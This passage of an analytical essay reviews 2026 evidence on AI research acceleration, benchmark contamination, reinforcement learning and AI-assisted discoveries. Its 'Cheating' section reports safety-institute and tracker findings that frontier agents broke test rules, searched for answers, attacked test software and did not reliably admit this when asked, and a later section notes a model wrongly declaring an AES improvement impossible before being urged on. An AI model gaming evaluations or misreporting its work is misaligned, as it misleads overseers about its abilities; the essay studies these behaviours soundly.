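The fourfold gain is probably too high, because it comes from a survey and people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them. In one 2025 trial, programmers were slower with AI. The survey also accompanied a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the fourfold gain and the 16 points do not correspond exactly.

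A larger problem is that staff time is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up around a third of the cost of developing AI models. Under their rule that an input's influence equals its share of spending, making staff four times as productive would multiply total research effort by only the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. That works out to 2.9% per point, which would make the loop about five times too weak.

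*b* may also be rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points can hide such a change. If productivity rose 1.5-fold over the first ten points and 2.7-fold over the last six, the average would still be 9%, but the figure for the last six would be 16%, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

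The figure of 1 for the return to research is no more certain. It is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort, assuming that both triple every year. The efficiency figure comes from the 2024 study of pretraining by Anson Ho and colleagues. The effort figure is based on staff numbers, which have grown two- to threefold a year, and on the supply of chips. If efficiency instead rises tenfold a year, Ho's more recent best guess, the return is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, so the fourfold gain would be enough. If research effort grows fivefold a year while efficiency triples, the threshold rises to about 23%. The method is also risky, because Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found that it probably overstated the return in chess by a lot.

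The figure of 6.5 is based on the assumption that better methods raise ability exactly as much as an equal increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods help mainly in large training runs, so better methods might achieve less when compute is fixed.

Two of the researchers who wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation also leaves out an economic loop, in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. That loop is slower, but it could help sustain an acceleration that AI research alone could not.

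Ramez Naam is more sceptical, concluding in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with only 1.8 times in the fourfold case above. With the other two estimates unchanged, Naam's range implies that each ECI point raises research productivity by only 1.5% to 3%, or 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold over 16 points. Counting salaries as a third of costs gives a result at the top of that range.

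Naam's figure is therefore plausible for the past two years, but it is less informative about the next two if *b* is rising quickly. He expects AI progress to be very rapid compared with other technologies, acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it, and calls for better data.

### Narrow and broad ability

An acceleration in AI research might not reach other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow ability*, which helps AI find better algorithms, from *broad ability*, which raises economic output. The feedback loop needs only narrow ability. AI could therefore keep getting better at improving itself, and at related work such as coding and mathematics, while progressing slowly in medicine or management for lack of suitable data.

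The sceptics' second claim would not fit this case well, because the gains in coding and mathematics would be real. But anyone who judged AI mainly by tests in those fields would overestimate its progress elsewhere. The gap between those fields and others might also close suddenly if an AI system that was good only at research on algorithms discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field.

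Even narrow progress can come in short spurts. If training involves two necessary processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, efficiency can at most double before further progress depends on the other, as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and less where checking an idea takes a large training run, such as designing a new kind of network.

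### Low-hanging fruit

Another way to use AI in research is to spend more on running existing models. In 2026, the economist Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty described the limits of this approach with an apple-picking model. In their model, AI agents quickly pick the apples within reach, which represent the easiest improvements, and further searching then finds almost nothing.

METR's experiment with the NanoGPT training contest is consistent with this pattern. The best agent's expenditure horizon was at most $3,300. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while the returns to extra spending on people fell much more slowly.

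They conclude that running more AI labour currently adds little to the feedback loop. However, the evidence comes from a single task, and contestants had already made the program about 30 times as fast, which left few easy improvements. Newer models also got further than older ones. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of AI may reach higher branches, even if it soon picks all the apples it can reach.

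### Choosing the right experiment

Much of a good researcher's value lies in *research taste*, which includes choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the last two using eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn kept the tasks secret so that no model could train on them. Each person or model tested proposed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single high-end chip.

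Twenty-four human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, attempted the tasks, and the best human attempt on each task served as the standard. A model's *compute multiplier* is the computing time the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert takes 20 hours and the model takes 10, the multiplier is 2.

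Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Between 2023 and December 2025, the best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% range 1.7 to 5.0).

Recent models have become much faster at reaching a good solution, but the quality of their final solutions has kept improving at its old pace. The researchers set a weak starting solution at 0 and the expert's result at 1, and found that the models' average score doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period. The apple-picking model would predict this pattern if models mostly got quicker at picking the apples within reach.

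Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having an AI model compare 540 solutions with the published literature. It found no new components, and most of the better solutions combined known methods. The human experts' solutions contained no new components either, so the tasks did not show a difference between people and AI in inventiveness. The eight tasks, which a person can tackle with one chip, may not require inventions.

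Jaffe and Sherburn also plotted the multiplier against the ECI, so it can be compared with the threshold in the work on self-improvement. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled every 4.6 ECI points, a gain of ln(2)/4.6, or about 15% per point, which equals the threshold. Before then, it doubled every 15.7 points, a gain of about 4% per point.

This is good evidence that AI's value to research is rising faster than before, but it does not show that the loop has become self-sustaining. The multiplier covers only the design and interpretation of experiments, and a laboratory also has to choose problems and run experiments too large for a single chip. The 95% range is also wide, from 8% to 22% per point.

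The tasks were also tidier than real research. On four of them, the researchers hid the scoring method from two models, and the models' multipliers fell by about half, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. Models judged results less carefully than people did. The strongest human experts measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

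Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting tool, the AI Futures Model. This raised the probability that improving research taste alone would lead to runaway growth from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these naive extrapolations because the calculation assumes that taste improves as fast in large-scale research as it does on their small tasks.

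### Figures from inside the laboratories

AI companies can observe their own research directly, but their published figures do not show how much faster it has become. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If Claude had taken over 26% of the existing work and helped with nothing else, people would have had only 74% left to do, and they could have finished the whole about 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, because Claude also assists with work that people lead and may do work that nobody had time for. It could be smaller if Claude took over the easiest tasks or people spent much of the saved time checking its results.

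OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started below 1%. Cunningham and colleagues take the increase as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research, which is reasonable given how many other uses OpenAI has for its chips. But compute is an input to research, so the increase doesn't show how much more the research produced. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithmic efficiency is not keeping pace, the return to research is below 1 and the loop is weaker than the calibration suggests.

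To find out, researchers would need to know how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and how fast each part is growing. No company publishes how much it spends on running AI for research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

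## Re-tests: how much of a higher score is real

Most measures of AI progress, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, depend on benchmark scores, which can rise without any gain in ability. The questions may have leaked into the training data (*contamination*), the developer may have trained the model on material that resembles the test, the questions may contain shortcuts, or the model may cheat. To detect these problems, researchers change something about the test and run it again. If a new model beats its predecessor by 20 points on a published test but by only 15 on a fresh test of equal difficulty, three-quarters of the gain remains.

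### Fresh copies of old tests

For several years developers compared models on GSM8K, a public set of grade-school mathematics problems. A version of GPT-3 solved about a third of them in 2021, and GPT-4 solved 92% in 2023. To check whether the problems had leaked into training data, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had people write about 1,200 new problems of similar difficulty, called GSM1k. In their 2024 paper, some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The gap tended to be larger for models that were better at predicting the text of the old problems, which suggests that these models had memorised some of that text.

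The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Even if leaks had inflated GPT-4's score by the full 8 points, 51 of the 59 points gained since GPT-3 would have been real. Leaks distorted comparisons between some models, but they explain little of the overall improvement.

For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple altered the old problems instead of replacing them. They turned 100 problems into templates so that they could change the names and numbers but keep the reasoning the same. All the models did worse when the numbers changed, though the best ones lost very little. In a harder version, the researchers added irrelevant details. To a question about how many kiwis somebody had picked, for example, they added that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted five. Scores fell by up to 65 points, and even OpenAI's early reasoning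 model o1-preview lost about 17. These models were relying partly on the shortcut of using every number in the question. But the study didn't test people, who also fall for trick questions.

Faulty questions can distort scores too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives an invalid-question rate of 42% for GSM8K, but this cannot be the rate for the whole test, since models could then hardly score above 90%. The underlying chart is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious items that turned out to be faulty. In that case, 42% would mean 21 faulty questions found in a test of more than a thousand.

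### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 another Apple team, Shojaee and colleagues, published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which sceptics quoted widely. They tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that they could make harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, and reasoning models did better on medium ones. On the hardest puzzles both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although their length limit allowed more. Giving the models the solution method hardly helped.

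In the best-known reply, Alex Lawsen pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving them. He also argued that the longest Hanoi solutions would not fit within the models' output limits, and that models could write a short program to print the moves. Lawsen later described the reply as a joke that contained mistakes, but he was right about the unsolvable puzzles.

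A score can also collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. A tower of *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the task. By the formula that Sinha and colleagues used for long tasks, a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve 7 discs 88% of the time, 10 discs 36% of the time and 12 discs less than 2% of the time. In their experiments, GPT-5 handled sums more than twice as long as the 10-disc solution.

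Solution length does not explain all the failures, however. One model Apple tested made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi before its first error, but failed after about four in a river-crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, while river crossings with many passengers are rare. The paper is therefore fair evidence that the models of early 2025 did better on familiar puzzles, but weak evidence that they could not reason.

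### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Current models still sometimes fail when researchers vary an easy question, but they fail less often and in different ways. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

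The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they could solve every family of questions. But when a model had to answer every variant correctly on every try, these five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest of the 12 models the researchers charted fell from almost 100% to 18.6% under this stricter rule.

The models therefore had the ability that each question tested, but did not always use it. The 86% is also close to what we would expect from a model that is right 97% of the time, which would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time if its errors were independent. A small error rate matters a great deal to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised, but it does not show that the 97% was false.

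The choice of questions also makes models look worse than they would on easy questions in general. In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues tested candidate questions on five models and kept only those that at least one model got wrong at least once in four tries. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months, and the company is collecting new questions that current models get wrong. If its makers keep refilling a test this way, it will always contain failures, even if those failures become rarer in ordinary use.

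Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. Vision was also a weak point in other tests. Stanford HAI reports that the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, in the same period that a Google model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning from pictures, the largest group of errors came from misreading or wrongly reconstructing the picture, ahead of faulty reasoning.

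Some older visual tests hid this weakness because models could answer some questions from the wording alone. For example, a model can guess that a banana is yellow without looking, because most bananas in photographs are yellow. Researchers can detect this by withholding the pictures and measuring how much of the score remains. *HumanSightBench* (2026) uses 2,876 questions written to resist such shortcuts, and the models it tested were consistently weak on visual tasks that people find easy. Gains on the older tests may therefore have exaggerated progress in vision, even where gains in mathematics were real.

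### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The clearest case of contamination in a major benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before it was fixed, then writes a change. It passes if the change satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 after engineers removed faulty problems from an older collection, and developers soon reported scores on it for almost every new model.

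In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required details that the description did not mention, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for.

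These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because the engineers looked only at problems that a strong model had trouble with. But the roughly 82 faulty problems they found make up 16% of the 500. If none of them could be solved honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the slow rise to 80.9% would reflect saturation rather than a slowdown in the models' progress.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One required a setting that the description did not mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had recalled the setting from a later version of the software. To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact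 details of the task. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and the fix for one problem when given only its identification number.

This proves contamination but doesn't show how much it raised the scores. A model may have memorized a few fixes and solved the rest by itself. OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but did not publish an estimate of how many points this added. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

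OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the test's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A review then judged about 30% of the problems to be broken. AI agents with a researcher checking their work counted 200, and human engineers counted 249.

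If all the broken problems had been impossible, no model could have scored much more than 70%, so at least 10 of the 80 points must have come from broken problems. Some of these had tests so lax that an incomplete fix would pass, and models may have guessed or remembered what the others required. Faults in a test can therefore make scores too high as well as too low. But the broken problems make up only about 30 points of the total, so they can't account for all of a 57-point rise.

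### Training aimed at the test

A developer can raise a model's score without leaked answers by training it on questions like those on the test. Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It has no fixed questions to leak, but Stanford HAI describes work by Singh and colleagues (2025) showing that companies with more Arena data can tune their models to its voters. In one experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training mix more than doubled its win rate on a test made from Arena questions.

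Singh and colleagues also criticised the practice of trying several private versions of a model and publishing only the best result, which raises scores by luck alone. If a company enters ten equally good versions, and chance typically moves a rating 8 points up or down, the best of the ten will score about 12 points too high on average. In March 2026 the top four companies on Arena were within 25 points of one another, so an error of that size could change their order. It would explain little of the rise of almost 200 points in the top score since 2023.

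The best protection against this kind of training is to use secret questions that differ from one another. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), Chollet's benchmark of abstract puzzles, works this way. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, keeps the puzzles for its official scores private and publishes the cost of each model's answers.

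In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of the first set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, at an estimated $4,500 per task. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro solved 90.5% at $11.64 per task, a slightly better result at about 1/390 of the cost. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 54% at about $16 per task in December 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved 85% at about $14 in February 2026. The best score rose by about 30 points in two months with no increase in cost per task.

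These gains on secret puzzles cannot come from memorised answers, but they may come partly from practice. The foundation noticed that a Gemini 3 model used the benchmark's standard colour code in its reasoning, although the code was not in the prompt, which suggests that its training data contained many such puzzles. By Chollet's definition, a model that has practised on thousands of similar puzzles has shown less intelligence than its score suggests. In March 2026 the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. At launch, people could complete the games, but the leading models scored below 1%. Those models all predate Claude Fable 5, so the result is weak evidence about the best models at the end of the year. But it shows that success on the first two sets of puzzles did not carry over directly to a new kind of task.

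### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Much of the rise in scores since 2024 came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it find answers it could already produce more often.

They used a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. To estimate pass@k for one problem, researchers collect *n* answers, count the correct ones, *c*, and calculate the chance that a random choice of *k* answers includes at least one of them:

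pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If two of ten answers are correct, there are 120 ways to choose three answers, and 56 of those choices include neither correct answer. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

A small example shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose a test has two problems. The original model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time but never solves B. Pass@1 has risen from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the original model is almost certain to solve both, while the trained one solves only A.

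Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using models with up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the originals usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, the team trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same source.

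| Training steps | Pass@1, practised problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on new problems nearly tripled, but the model could solve about 43 fewer of them in 256 attempts. The table also shows that after 150 steps, accuracy had risen by 16.2 points on the practised problems and 14.9 on the new ones, so 92% of the gain carried over. As the model kept training on the same problems, a smaller share of its improvement was real. After 450 steps, only 56% of the total gain carried over, including just a fifth of the points gained in the last 300 steps.

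The team also had other evidence that the trained models had learned nothing new. On a contest with 30 problems, the original model solved 23 in repeated attempts and the trained model solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. The original model also assigned high probability to the text of the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, raised the score at every number of attempts, so it seemed to add ability.

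The results vary more than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers compared six training algorithms, and after 256 attempts on the new problems, three of the trained models scored slightly higher than the original model. On an easier test, all six did. The loss of range in the table came from one algorithm, mostly late in training.

### Disputes over the finding

With enough attempts, a model may reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through bad reasoning or luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Another model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. By this stricter measure, a model with 32 billion parameters did better after reinforcement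 learning than before it at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

They also explain how training that rewards only answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts use correct reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while faulty reasoning does so 10% of the time. The average attempt then succeeds 34% of the time. Attempts with correct reasoning do better than this average, so training makes them more common and attempts with faulty reasoning rarer.

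But the argument only works if at least one attempt succeeds, so it does not explain how a model could learn to solve a problem it always fails. Lucky guesses don't fully explain the earlier results either. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 very hard problems it had solved, and for 24 of them the model had produced at least one correct line of reasoning. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

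Which measure to use depends on what one means by ability. A model that solves a problem only once in 256 attempts is of little use on that problem to someone who cannot recognise the right answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting the problems that a model solves with at least a chosen success rate. If that rate is 50%, the original model in the example solves neither problem A nor problem B, and the trained model solves A. By this standard, training has increased the number of problems the model can solve.

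Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the loss to problems that the original model solves only rarely. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight training attempts, so it usually has no success to learn from. Training on other problems can also push the model away from the rare solution, which the original model would find 92% of the time if given 256 attempts. Zhou tried keeping the model close to its original behaviour on such problems and training it as usual on the rest. Compared with standard training, this improved both single-try accuracy and the number of problems solved at least once in many attempts. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly found that rewarding success across a group of attempts, rather than each attempt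 separately, could raise pass@k.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that raising pass@1 always lowers pass@k. Its proof assumes that training only changes how often a model uses each of a fixed set of strategies. Because this assumption rules out learning new strategies, the proof does not show whether real models can learn them.

The best counterexample comes from a task in which the starting model was weaker. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion parameters that writes formal specifications, precise statements of what a program should do. Given 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 85.7% of the problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after. The trained model solved 33 problems that the earlier version never did, and failed on only one that the earlier version had solved. It also did better with eight attempts than the earlier version did with 256.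 Cheng and colleagues saw a similar gain on BoxNet, the task that their original model seldom solved.

Reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do, at least within a few hundred attempts, but standard training often doesn't, especially in mathematics the original model can already partly do. No finite number of attempts can prove that the original model would never have found a solution.

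### Cheating

A model that works as an agent can also pass a test by cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, describes one form of cheating in which the agent solves a task using information it would not have in the real setting the test imitates. In SWE-bench Verified, for instance, it might look up the fix that was later made to the code.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models try to cheat by having an AI monitor read records of them working on its cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters while following stated rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to break the rules. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the software running the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by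 Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases.

Asking the models about their cheating did not reliably reveal it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI found no clear relation between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. AISI's staff believe that no undetected cheating has raised its published scores because they review the records by hand, but this review takes time. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

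In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published data on how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

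Even low rates add up over many tasks. If every task offers the same opportunity to cheat, an agent with a rate of 4.1% is more likely than not to have cheated at least once after 17 tasks, and one with a rate of 0.8% after 87. These rates don't measure how much of a benchmark score comes from cheating, because many tests offer fewer opportunities and an attempt can fail or be caught. The two companies with the strongest public models also have the lowest rates, so cheating is unlikely to explain much of those models' lead, but a high score from a model that cheats half the time needs much closer inspection.

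### How much of the gain survives

In mathematics, most of the gain holds up on new problems. The leading models of 2024 did about as well on new grade-school problems as on old ones, and even in the long training run by Yue and colleagues, the model kept more than half of its gain on problems it had not practised. The gains on secret ARC puzzles are also too large for leaks to explain. In software, the broken problems in SWE-Bench Pro could account for at most about half of the 57-point rise in scores, but nobody has measured how much of the rest came from remembered fixes. Vision is the weakest case, because older tests let models score points without looking at the picture.

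It is harder to say whether the share of a higher score that survives re-testing is growing. The best models now handle altered questions that misled earlier models, and recent models have the lowest cheating rates. But developers also train on more material that resembles the tests, and public questions become less trustworthy the longer they are online. The experiment by Yue and colleagues shows that the surviving share can shrink during a single training run while the score keeps rising.

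To measure directly whether the real share of score gains is rising or falling, researchers would have to write a fresh copy of the same test every year and give it to both old and new models. They have mostly written one fresh copy of each test and then moved on to a harder test. The existing re-tests therefore provide better evidence that more than half of the measured gain is real in mathematics, and probably in software, than that this share is changing.

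## Results outside tests: discoveries, finished work and productivity

In 2026, AI systems produced several results, mostly in mathematics and computer science, that they could not have memorised because nobody had found them before. Evidence from ordinary work is harder to interpret, and some of it is evidence against real improvement.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann had posed the problem in 1859, and it was the most famous open question in mathematics. The hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some easily located ones at the negative even numbers. If that is true, the standard formulas for counting primes can never be far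 wrong. For instance, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and Carl Friedrich Gauss's method gives about 78,627 (Datta 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*).

Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. It was 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, said in a statement that they had "full confidence" in the proof (quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They had to check that every step was valid and that the code proved the Riemann hypothesis rather than a slightly different statement. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement.

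Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why using one program to check another's output is not circular. The part of Lean that judges proofs is a small program that applies fixed rules of logic and has nothing in common with a language model. Programmers have also written versions of it in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

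IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that relied on some mathematics he had not mastered. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human fully understands the proof yet. One team has since cut it to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of its original length, which should make it easier to understand.

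It is too early to know how original Alpöge and Claude's proof is. An OpenAI model had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in October. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that the October proof combined many ideas that people had "toyed with" but never put together. His first impression was that Alpöge and Claude's proof was quite different.

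The proof came much sooner than most people expected. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A panel of skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. Only six months earlier, OpenAI had announced the first solution by a language model to a fairly well-known open problem. Anthropic had earlier set an unreleased version of Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. That attempt failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

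This sequence is hard to reconcile with the claim that models were only getting better at looking clever. It is weaker evidence on whether progress is speeding up, because nobody has a scale for the difficulty of open problems. Counting results doesn't help much either, because the count for any month depends on when companies choose to publish. OpenAI released 706 results in a single batch in October.

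### A faster algorithm for old problems

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) describes the division of work between people and machine in more detail. The paper deals with two textbook problems. In 3SUM, a program has to decide whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero, which takes about *n*² steps by the usual method. In all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), it has to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, which takes about *n*³ steps. After decades of work, researchers had found only small savings that left the exponents at 2 and 3. Many concluded that the exponents could not be lowered and used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

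The new algorithms lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, going from *n*² to *n*^1.9992 saves about 1% of the steps, and saving half would require a list of about 10^376 numbers. The gain is worthless in practice, since more complicated algorithms also have overheads that this comparison ignores. But theorists wanted to know whether the exponents could fall at all, and showing that they could overturned two of the field's main assumptions.

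Both algorithms depend on a faster way to calculate selected entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. This method adapts one published in 1982, which calculates every entry, by leaving out the steps needed only for the other entries. Known translations between problems then extend the speedup to 3SUM and shortest paths. Researchers had devised most of these translations to show that problems were hard.

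An Anthropic employee asked an internal model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, but the model developed the algorithm instead, writing 16 million tokens without human input. Anthropic shared the result with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September 2026. They simplified and strengthened it, replaced part of the model's argument with known results, and extended the method to other problems. An Anthropic model later checked the main results in Lean.

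The two researchers had tried similar approaches without success, using other formulas from the same area, so the model found something that experts had missed. It combined known material, more than 40 years old, in a new way, as much human mathematics does.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a method for signing digital messages, designed to stay secure even against quantum computers. Its designers had proposed it as a US standard, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key strength. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

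The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography. Most of the human help was project management, such as advice on how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One rejected the key idea too early, and another showed that it worked.

HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew their proposal the day after Anthropic published it, according to The Hacker News (2026). Nobody was using HAWK, and its larger versions remain impractical to attack. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that doubling the key size could in theory restore the lost security but would make the scheme less efficient.

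In the same project, the model improved the best attack of its kind on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. That form has 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the usual 10, so the attack does not threaten AES itself. At first the model did not try, responding that improvement was impossible, and a researcher had to send several messages urging it to look for new ideas. It then found the attack in about a week. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct, because it is far too slow to run in full. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify, since anyone can run the demonstration on a small key.

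### Why checkable fields come first

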